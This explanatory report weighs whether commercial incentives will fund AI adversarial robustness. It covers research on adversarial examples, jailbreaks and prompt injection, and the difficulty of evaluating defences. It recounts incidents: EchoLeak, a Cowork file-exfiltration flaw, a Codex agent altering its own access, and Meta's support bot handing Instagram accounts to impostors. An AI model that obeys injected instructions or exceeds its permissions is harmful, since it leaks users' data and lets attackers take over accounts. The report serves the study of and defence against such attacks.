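# Will commercial incentives solve adversarial robustness? Profitable AI systems, their vulnerabilities and the money spent on them

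## What is the argument that profits will pay for robustness?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone designs inputs to make it fail. The systems discussed here use machine learning, which means that engineers fit a model to large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules. The model then labels pictures, answers questions or carries out tasks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny deliberate changes to a picture could make such a model mislabel it. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but others have broken most of them, and the problem remains unsolved.

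One argument is that companies had little reason to pay for robustness while nobody lost much when an AI system failed, but will have a strong reason once they earn large sums from systems that attackers can exploit. Gleave (2023) set out this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does research on AI safety.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

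An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a well-known one in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An image classifier, a model that labels pictures, recognises a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that a person can hardly see, the same classifier labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

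An attacker can find such a change by calculation. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which means they calculate how the model's error would shift if each parameter moved slightly, then move all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture instead of the parameters, so anyone with the means to train the model also has the means to attack it. Let L(θ, x, y) be the error of a model with parameters θ on a picture x whose true label is y. Developers look for the θ that makes L small on average over many pictures. The attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for a small change δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) large.

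A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a tutoring chatbot to offer hints but refuse to hand over finished homework. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the chatbot writes the play, including the answers.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's interest. Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to compare kettles, and one seller's page includes a line in white letters on a white background telling any AI reader to rank that seller's kettle first. The assistant then recommends that kettle. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST,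 traces prompt injection to the way these systems join untrusted text to a more trusted party's instructions, so the model receives both as one run of text. It calls the kettle type "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker controls something the system reads and never has to type to it.

Each of these attacks exploits the difference between average and worst-case behaviour. A developer who tests a model on a sample of ordinary inputs learns how often it fails on similar inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Suppose a model mishandles one message in ten million, and its users send a million messages a day. Ordinary use would produce a failure about once every ten days, which most businesses could tolerate. But someone who finds one of the bad messages can send it a thousand times in a morning.

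The two measures can differ greatly. Carlini describes a defence, published at a leading security conference, whose classifier got 92% of ordinary test images right. He noticed that the paper's own attack pushed the images in a direction that made the classifier more accurate. He reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

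Systems with superhuman skill can also be vulnerable. Gleave and several colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go-playing system stronger than any human. Their program used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. This win rate is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. Go ought to have been a hard case for attackers, because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent.

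There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that training alone can remove every weakness. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. The result doesn't show that anyone can find that prompt, and a prompt that nobody can find does little harm. Testing and repair can still make attacks so difficult that most attackers won't attempt them, and companies mostly pay for that kind of robustness.

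### The argument as FAR.AI published it

The profit argument takes up only a few paragraphs of Gleave's essay, which is mainly a warning. Gleave thinks AI systems are likely to stay exploitable even as they grow more capable. He worries most about the helper models that developers use to train or check a more powerful model. For instance, a reward model scores the main model's answers during training. If it gives high scores to some kind of nonsense, training will push the main model towards producing it. Gleave offers profit as a reason to think the problem might be solved later.

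Almost a decade of research had brought limited progress by March 2023, but he considers that effort small compared with the resources people will devote to the problem after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. He writes that people in 2023 were mostly not losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities, but that they will have far more to lose once a large fraction of the world's output depends on vulnerable systems. Spending on robustness could then easily match all spending on information security in 2023, or even rival a nation's defence budget. Either sum would be at least a hundred times the funding for adversarial machine learning in 2023.

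The comparison concerns only the size of the budget, so it doesn't show how much robustness the money would buy. Information security is a sobering precedent. Gleave notes that most major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let a stranger take control remotely. Most attackers can no longer find one, whereas machine-learning systems are often alarmingly easy to exploit. If robustness followed the same course, large spending would make attacks rare and difficult but not impossible.

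Research may also get cheaper. Many paths to transformative AI involve systems that automate parts of scientific work, and these systems could work on robustness too. This would multiply the effect of larger budgets. If a company's budget rises tenfold while the cost of an experiment falls to a tenth, it can run a hundred times as many experiments, though it won't necessarily make a hundred times as much progress.

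Gleave concedes that attackers can use the same tools and will have more to steal. He hopes for a shift that favours defenders, and thinks this more likely if there are technical solutions that are hard to find but extremely hard to defeat once found, as happened with modern ciphers. So even in its original form, the argument depends on a good defence existing as well as on money to search for it.

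### What would count as a solution, and when

Gleave counts adversarial robustness as solved if AI systems "cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes". He means this as a low bar that tolerates bounded errors. Robustness would still count as solved if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more resources in a trade. The same holds if they could divert most of a system's resources for a while, provided the damage is not permanent and they eventually run out of tricks.

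He gives a toy example of a tolerable flaw. A reward model for a self-driving car gives +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing, but it also wrongly gives +3 for circling the block whenever the car sees a certain sequence of stickers on road signs. Anyone with the right stickers can make a car trained on those scores drive in circles, but the car will still avoid crashing.

This definition fits awkwardly with the profit argument. A taxi company would pay a good deal to stop its cars from circling, and few businesses could ignore a permanent 10% loss on their trades. Such losses show up in company accounts, but the definition allows them. It rules out catastrophe, which may never have happened before, may fall mostly on people outside the company, and may cause more damage than the company could pay for. Companies could therefore spend heavily and successfully on reducing their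 own losses without solving the problem in the sense that matters to him. Conversely, a world safe from catastrophic exploitation might still have plenty of profitable fraud.

His subjective probabilities were 20% for a solution before transformative AI, 45% for a solution after it, and 35% for no solution ever. The 20% reflects the chance of an unexpected insight, or of gradual improvement as models become generally more capable. The 45% accounts for the expected influx of money. The 35% reflects the idea that progress in machine learning tends to help both attack and defence. He would be surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but attacks from 2040 might well work.

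He gave an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive with the problem still open. If it does, his figures imply a 56% chance (45 out of 80) of a later solution. That is only slightly better than even, although it allows for budgets on the scale of national defence and for automated research. He also expected most of the new money to come after transformative AI, so he was not predicting an early solution. He says that in this scenario the precursors of transformative AI will still be vulnerable.

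However, he expects the incentive to strengthen as companies deploy profitable but vulnerable systems, which happens gradually. If he is right, some of the effect should be visible well before AI becomes transformative.

### Premises that evidence can test

For profits to deliver robustness, all of the following have to hold, at least roughly:

1. Attacks on AI systems cause large losses.
2. The losses fall on those who can fix the problem.
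3. They respond by spending on robustness rather than on something else.
4. The spending works.
5. Attackers do not gain as much as defenders from the same growth in money and technology.
6. The money comes in time.

A vulnerability costs a company nothing until someone exploits it. Carlini says of his own example that nobody is actually going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. Attackers may also find easier methods. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023), an essay first printed in 2020, describes a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a gun, and notes that an intruder could get the same result by breaking into the computer and swapping the two labels. If most criminals go through the surrounding software, models can stay fragile for years without costing their owners much, and the budget for robustness will stay small. But theft is only part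 of the incentive, because a company also loses revenue, even without an attack, if customers who fear prompt injection refuse to let its assistant access their bank accounts.

Who bears the loss matters as much as its size. A developer trains a model and sells access to it, and a deployer builds the model into its own product or operations. Economists call the harm that either one's decisions cause to others a negative externality. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market with one developer and several competing deployers. The deployers bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or penalties. The developer bears no direct loss and gains from a safer model only through the access fees it can negotiate. Competition generally leads the deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the developer may invest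 too little because the fees give it only part of the value its work creates. This is a problem for the profit argument because the developer's safety training benefits every deployer, while a deployer's own training benefits only itself. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its results rest on assumptions about bargaining and competition rather than observations of AI companies.

Even a company that bears the whole loss can respond without making its systems more robust. It can refund the victims, take out insurance, rewrite its contracts so that customers carry the risk, or avoid looking too closely for faults. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that economic incentives may keep AI companies from thoroughly studying or publicising faults that could hurt their products' sales or regulatory treatment. The lawsuits it cites concern matters such as copyright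 and chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, so they are relevant to robustness only by analogy.

Whether robustness is the better investment depends on what customers reward. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) presents a theorem about a market in which AI agents must show greater robustness to qualify for higher tiers of work. Under the paper's assumptions about demand and supply in those tiers, improving an agent's robustness earns more than improving its capability. This advantage shrinks towards zero if most of the demand is in the lowest tier, and the paper warns against assuming the result holds in early or highly concentrated markets. The market for the most capable models has only a handful of developers, so that warning probably applies to it.

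A company could partly solve the problem by instead paying to restrict what its system can access, so that a successful attack achieves little. Gleave favours a version of this for the helper models, and likens it to limiting a program's privileges on a computer. A fragile model that cannot reach anything important would even meet his definition of "solved". But customers pay for what a system can do, so a company that restricts its system will always have a reason to loosen the restrictions later.

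Similarly, the robustness tax is the accuracy, usefulness, speed or money that someone gives up to make a system more robust. According to Gleave, a leading defence of 2022 classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, which undefended classifiers had achieved four years earlier. A company might have a working defence but leave it switched off because customers prefer the product without it. More research could lower the tax, but doubling the budget doesn't guarantee a breakthrough in a given year.

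*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares current safety training to the cat-and-mouse game of cybersecurity, in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. In such a contest, security depends less on the defenders' total spending than on how the cost of a successful attack compares with what the attacker gains, and a system that earns more is also a more lucrative target. The Go experiments show how little training an attacker can need. A program that started from random play was winning decisively against the original KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, and against a hardened version after 6%. Hardening increased the training the attacker needed twentyfold, but that was still a small fraction of the defender's.

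How soon the money is needed depends on the harm a vulnerability could cause. A retailer can wait some years to fix an assistant that recommends the wrong kettle. The helper models must be robust while a developer trains the first transformative system, but according to Gleave the largest sums arrive only afterwards. He thinks developers could protect a vulnerable system from outsiders in the meantime by training it on a network with no outside connection or by limiting who may use it. Neither measure protects a reward model from the main model, because the reward model has to read the main model's answers to score them.

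## How large was the earlier research effort, and what did it achieve?

The profit argument works only if past research effort was small. Academic researchers publish their work, so the number of papers roughly measures their effort.

### Counting the papers

For years Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, he described the list as unfiltered and said it had more than 1,000 papers (Carlini, 2018). He stopped adding to it in September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries, according to *New pages*, a notice from the Waseda University research group that has continued the list. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers, for a total of 16,503.

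An unfiltered list measures activity, not achievement. It contains attacks as well as defences, and weak papers as well as good ones.

The Waseda group selects papers using a program that searches new papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before or instead of formal publication. The program weights each word in a paper by how often it occurs there and how rare it is elsewhere. From these weights it calculates the probability that the paper belongs on the list, and the group includes every paper that scores at least 40%. The program learned from Carlini's entries, so its selections reflect his judgment of which papers to include.

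In a test on papers it had not seen, the program scored an AUC of 0.998, which means it ranked a randomly chosen paper that belonged above one that didn't 99.8% of the time. It can still admit many wrong papers, because most new papers are about something else. If it screened 100,000 unrelated papers and wrongly accepted 0.5% of them, it would add 500 false entries.

The 226 entries for August 2026 show how broad the list is. Attacks on image models and defences against them appear near the top, while jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a model learns from, appear further down. One paper with a score of 71% evaluates the detection of machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and another with 67% tests quantum machine learning on attacks against power systems. Judging by their titles, these two have little to do with adversarial robustness.

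The count also misses unpublished work. Companies keep some of their research private, and a team that spends a year on a defence that doesn't work may publish nothing.

### What the research may have cost

By this report's own estimate, the research cost between $0.7 billion and $2.7 billion. The estimate assumes that each of Carlini's 13,697 papers took between half a year and a full year of one person's work, and that a year of work cost between $100,000 and $200,000, including overheads. Neither assumption comes from a survey of researchers, so the total should be checked under different ones.

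| Assumption | Papers | Person-years per paper | Cost of a person-year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 13,697 | 0.5 to 1 | $100,000 to $200,000 | $0.7 to $2.7 billion |
| Including papers up to September 2026 | 16,503 | 0.5 to 1 | $100,000 to $200,000 | $0.8 to $3.3 billion |
| Only half the papers are relevant | 6,849 | 0.5 to 1 | $100,000 to $200,000 | $0.3 to $1.4 billion |
| Mostly students, working quickly | 13,697 | 0.25 to 0.5 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $0.2 to $0.7 billion |
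| Mostly senior staff, with costly computing | 13,697 | 1 to 2 | $200,000 to $300,000 | $2.7 to $8.2 billion |

Even the highest total covers about twelve years of work worldwide. The main estimate averages $57 million to $228 million a year, but the field grew quickly, so recent years must have cost more than early ones. At the pace of the year to September 2026 (roughly 2,900 papers), the same assumptions give $150 million to $600 million a year.

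Grant records would be a better basis for this estimate than assumed salaries. They could include the budget of GARD, a programme on defending machine learning against deception run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The estimate has not been checked against such records and is reliable only to within a factor of several. It still supports Gleave's description of the effort as small beside a national defence budget. The effort was not negligible, however. Thousands of researchers worked on the problem, many of them on the same version of it.

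### Image classifiers and small perturbations

That version uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. The attacker may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change δ must satisfy |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value i. A person can normally still recognise what the altered picture shows.

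Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under the most damaging changes an attacker can make within this limit. Researchers can't try every possible change, so they test with the strongest attacks they have. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of defences by this measure. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

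Most of the successful defences are forms of adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right label for the attacked picture. With L again standing for the error of a model with parameters θ, adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the developer's. In practice, the developer alternates between searching for a damaging δ for each picture and adjusting θ to reduce the error on the damaged pictures. This slows training because each adjustment requires an attack first.

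The earliest defence listed in an old copy of the RobustBench table appeared at a conference in 2018. The later rows below come from that copy and from the newer table by Croce and colleagues.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
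| Best from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Random guessing would get 10% of the labels right, so an undefended classifier under attack does worse than chance. The best model from 2024 does far better under attack, and is also more accurate on ordinary pictures than the 2018 defence. The research therefore made models more robust, but an attacker can still make the best one mislabel about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

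Progress also slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between the 2018 defence and late 2020, but by only 8 points over the next four years or so. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says the early trend had made him optimistic, because extrapolating it gave about 90% by the time of his talk. He says progress plateaued instead.

The 2024 record still stood in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the same model in first place. This may reflect researchers' interests as much as the difficulty of the problem. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 98 CIFAR-10 models on the ranking with this attack limit and found none from after 2024, so no newer models had competed for the record. Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for a model that RobustBench lists at 73.10%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

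Bunzel's main subject is the robustness tax. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 labels 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the defended models fall short of it by 12 points on average. Part of that gap comes from the defended models' older or weaker designs. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap is 7.6 points. The ten most robust models do better than most, trailing the best ordinary classifier by about 6 points. That is still a large gap because the best ordinary classifier makes so few mistakes. The 2024 record holder mislabels 6.3% of unaltered pictures, more than twelve times the ordinary classifier's 0.5%.

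Defended models usually lose more accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, they trail ordinary models of similar design by 17.5 points on average. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the gap is 8.5 points even though the attacker may change each pixel value only half as much. A business whose customers rarely encounter an attacker would struggle to justify such losses.

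### Attempts to harden Go programs

KataGo lost 97% of its games to the trained adversary described in the previous section, even though Go seems a more promising setting for robustness. An opponent can only make legal moves, and there is no known reason why resisting strange opponents should make a program weaker against normal ones.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, because KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of its authors learned to do this and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The adversary could win even when KataGo examined as many as ten million positions before each move.

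A person can learn to defend against the trick from a short explanation, so a program that plays better than any person ought to be able to learn the defence too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of teaching it. They tested each with an adaptive attack, training a new adversary against the hardened program.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest method. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The hardened program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had, and its win rate went back up to 92%.

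They also found a different trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This trick won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, well above the 64 at which it is already superhuman. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's practice games in February 2024. Another adversary, which used a larger ring, still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.

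Next, Tseng and colleagues trained the program to beat the latest adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. By the end, the program could reliably beat every adversary it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which had used 26% as much computing power as the program, still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions a move. A new adversary, trained without playing the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 positions a move and had used less than 5% as much computing power as the program. It too used a ring, and it left many of its own stones open to capture.

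In their last attempt, Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of neural network inside the program. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and this might have explained why it misread large rings. They trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to play at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it as well. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, because a copy has the same blind spots and never exploits them.

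The hardened programs became harder to beat. The 56% win rate against the May 2024 version is well below the original 97%, although KataGo was examining sixteen times as many positions in the later test. A defender who only wanted to make attacks harder could count this as progress. But the programs learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general danger they pose, so each new variation required another round of training.

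These were also small projects. The paper has five authors, and nobody loses much money if KataGo loses a game. The experiments show that a few sensible defences fail in a favourable setting, but not that a hundred times the effort would fail too.

### Was the problem too hard, or the effort misdirected?

This modest return on what was probably a billion dollars or more has two possible explanations. Robustness may be so difficult that no sum of this size could have achieved much more, or researchers may have spent the money badly, on defences that nobody tested properly and problems that did not arise in practice. A company losing money to attacks could correct bad spending by demanding results, but that would do little if no known method solves the problem.

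There is good evidence that money was spent badly. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes how Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues spent two months on thirteen published defences and broke all of them. Carlini had expected to find that the field had improved. An earlier study, which he also worked on, examined the defences at a leading conference in 2018. Most of them only disrupted the calculation that attackers use to find a harmful change, without making the model more robust, and small adjustments to the attack got around this.

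By 2020 ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack on their own defence, which was an improvement. But the attacks were too weak, and the defences failed for the same reason as before. Several papers argued at length that their results did not come from a disrupted calculation, but according to Carlini all of them were wrong.

In the old RobustBench table, two defences published at major conferences are almost as fragile as a model with no defence. One, from a computer vision conference in 2019, has a robust accuracy of 0.28%, and the other, from a machine-learning conference in 2020, has 0.26%.

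Carlini blames the incentives as well as the difficulty of the work. Each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving fifty to a hundred new defences, and too few reviewers knew how to test them. Authors had little reason to test their own, because someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely publish. Reviewers also preferred defences that claimed to stop every kind of attack. Carlini thinks this drove out honest papers about narrower protection, even though security engineers normally begin by deciding which attackers they need to stop.

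In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues made a similar complaint about the choice of problem, arguing that most papers on defences studied toy games with no connection to a specific security concern. A real attacker has no reason to keep the change in each colour value within 8 steps if putting a sticker on the object works just as well. The limit made defences easy to compare, but a model can do well under it and badly against other changes to a picture. Croce and colleagues report that an undefended classifier correctly labelled 74.4% of pictures with simulated fog, while three models with adversarial training correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of damage to a picture, so fog is an unusually bad case.

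Research on defences would probably have looked different if it had had paying customers. Bunzel points out that papers on defences almost never report how accurate the same model would be without the defence. A company that reads that a defended model is 84% accurate can't tell whether the defence lowers accuracy by 2 points, which might be acceptable, or by 10, which might make the product unusable. Any buyer would ask for this number, so the fact that researchers could leave it out for a decade suggests that few buyers were reading their papers.

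However, bad spending doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Progress on CIFAR-10 slowed among the best defences, after RobustBench had begun to filter out the worst. Its maintainers exclude models that merely disrupt the attacker's calculation, so the top of the table largely reflects real gains. The Go experiments also count against the optimistic reading, because Tseng and colleagues had a clear measure of success and tested every defence against freshly trained adversaries.

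Image classifiers are also unusually easy to test. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini contrasts them with ordinary software, where people have to look for bugs one at a time. Researchers could find a classifier's mistakes almost automatically, but even the best researchers made slow progress on robustness.

Carlini concedes that the field may have set itself too hard a task by giving the attacker complete access to the model and control over every pixel. Companies have an easier task because they can keep a model's parameters secret and limit how often a stranger may query it. Secrecy alone would not have been enough in Go, though, because KataGo's adversaries could not see its parameters, only how its network evaluated any position they chose.

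On balance, a field with better incentives would have wasted far less effort and might have learned sooner which defences work. It is much less clear that such a field would have found a defence that holds against new attacks. If it would not have, commercial funding should bring a quick improvement as companies discard the defences that never worked, followed by slower and more expensive gains.

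### Language models make the research harder

Since the release of widely used chatbots, many researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models, where companies have more at stake. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

They first complain that success is now harder to define. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. It is also hard to limit what an attacker may do, since any text might trigger a bad answer, and an attacker can even retrain a model whose parameters are public. At the other extreme, a user can technically make a chatbot produce harmful text by asking it to repeat a harmful sentence the user just typed, but this reveals nothing worth fixing.

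Attacks on text are also harder to find automatically. An image attack can change each colour value slightly and check whether the error rises, but words can't be changed by small amounts in this way. Automated methods therefore work less well on text and often produce gibberish. People still find the most damaging prompts by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a character or by steering it toward bad outputs over a long conversation. This also makes defence harder, because adversarial training needs a constant supply of strong attacks.

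It is also hard to tell whether a defence works. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, since reading thousands of them takes too long. The judge may count harmless answers as successful attacks just because they aren't refusals. An attack that works on the model being tested may also work on the judge. In the extreme case, a developer could build the judge into the defence and block every answer it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score, but it might still let through harmful answers that the judge misses.

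Rando and colleagues also complain that companies change their models without notice, so outsiders can't repeat an experiment. This matters less for the profit argument, because a developer knows which version it is running and can test it in private. The vagueness of "harmful" and the lack of a good automatic attack are harder for a developer to avoid.

The paper also reports more hopeful views. Preventing one kind of behaviour might be simpler than labelling every picture correctly, because a model can refuse whenever it is unsure. Several imperfect safeguards together might make attacks rare enough for practical purposes, even if nobody can prove that they always work. This would probably appeal to companies, which mostly want to reduce their losses and don't particularly need a proof.

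After his talk, Carlini was asked whether text would be easier to defend than images. He said it might be, because a text prompt gives an attacker far fewer choices than an image with a million adjustable colour values. He was more worried about testing the defences. He said he could tell within two days whether a new defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. A company that buys a defence for a language model may therefore not learn whether it works until attackers try to break it.

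## What do attacks on deployed AI systems cost, and who pays?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), Gleave wrote that people were mostly not losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities. Raff, Benaroch and Farris took a similar view in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). They reviewed attacks from the research literature and found limited evidence of them in practice. They concluded that many threats did not justify the cost of a more robust model, because an attack was unlikely or other security measures would deal with it better.

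If the profit argument is right, losses should grow as companies earn more from systems that attackers can exploit. Those earnings have grown greatly since 2023, so we can now check whether the losses have grown too.

### How much revenue is exposed?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter, which was about 400 times its revenue for all of 2023. These figures come from documents that Anthropic filed with US regulators before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

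OpenAI is still a private company, and its third-quarter figures come from unnamed people who had seen them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* gives the revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the operating loss.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
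| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Basis for the quarterly figures | Company filings | Unnamed sources |

Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's figure appears in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, and OpenAI's in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which says OpenAI's figure had not changed in two months. That is hard to reconcile with *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026), a late-September report that also relied on unnamed sources. The later, lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, so the comparison between them is rough.

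A developer's revenue shows what it could lose if its customers left, but it is a poor measure of what attackers could steal. A law firm, for example, might pay a few thousand dollars a month for an assistant that reads files worth millions to a rival. The total value of what these systems can access is probably much larger than the developers' revenue, but nobody has measured it well.

AI companies can also lose money despite their revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a loss in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue.

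So the largest developers currently pay for robustness partly with investors' money, and robustness competes with their other expenses. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Still, spending on all past research on adversarial examples was at most $2.7 billion by the main estimate, about 2% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. A developer of this size could fund a great deal of research before making a profit if it thought the losses from attacks were worth preventing.

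### Flaws that researchers found first

Many of the best-known attacks on AI products never hurt anyone. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. According to Microsoft, no customer was harmed.

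The known loss from EchoLeak is therefore zero. But the flaw could have exposed almost anything Copilot could read if criminals had found it before researchers did.

A similar report appeared in January 2026 about Cowork, an Anthropic product that automates office tasks using the files on a person's computer. According to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026), a malicious document could make Cowork send the user's files to an attacker's account without further approval. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was restricting Cowork's access to files. The article mentions no victims, but it says the flaw already existed in Claude, unrepaired, before it carried over to Cowork. If so, Anthropic released the product despite a weakness that had not yet cost anyone money.

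In another much-discussed case, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A stranger could post a public bug report that caused a programmer's AI agent to reveal code from private projects. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, a summary of a report by the network equipment company Cisco, lists this among documented cases, but as a demonstration it doesn't count toward the losses.

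The longest list of flaws comes from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. In June 2026 it published a report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition listed threats that seemed plausible, while the new one cites known flaws, vendors' warnings or reports of breaches for nearly every category. Prompt injection plays a part in six of OWASP's ten categories of risk.

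Much of the new material concerns coding agents. One flaw in Cursor, a popular coding tool, let an attacker run harmful code through commands that the user had approved in advance as safe. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's own output could change which parts of the computer the agent was allowed to access.

OWASP also counted security advisories, which are public notices of flaws. The workflow tool n8n had 57, Anthropic's Claude Code had 22, and the next three projects had 39 between them. These counts are a poor guide to losses, because popular projects with careful security teams attract more scrutiny and publish more advisories than obscure ones. Most advisories also concern flaws that were reported rather than exploited.

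### Attacks that did real damage

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant to help Instagram users with account problems. Attackers opened a chat and pretended to be the locked-out owner of someone else's account. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant would add a new email address to the account as part of its normal password reset procedure. The attacker could then take over the account.

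Instructions spread on Telegram at the end of May. Over one weekend, attackers put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's dormant account and on a senior US Space Force official's account. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) also lists the cosmetics retailer Sephora as a victim and says that attackers had used the trick for months before Meta issued an emergency fix. Some attackers offered the stolen account names for sale, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta said on the Monday that it had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts on the Tuesday, and people on the Telegram channels claimed that the trick still worked.

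This is the clearest recent case of attackers talking a deployed AI system into harming people, but a more robust model may not have been the remedy. Meta could have required proof of identity before the assistant could change an email address, and then it would not have mattered how persuasive the attacker was. Raff and his co-authors had this kind of measure in mind when they said that many companies could manage the risk without robust machine learning.

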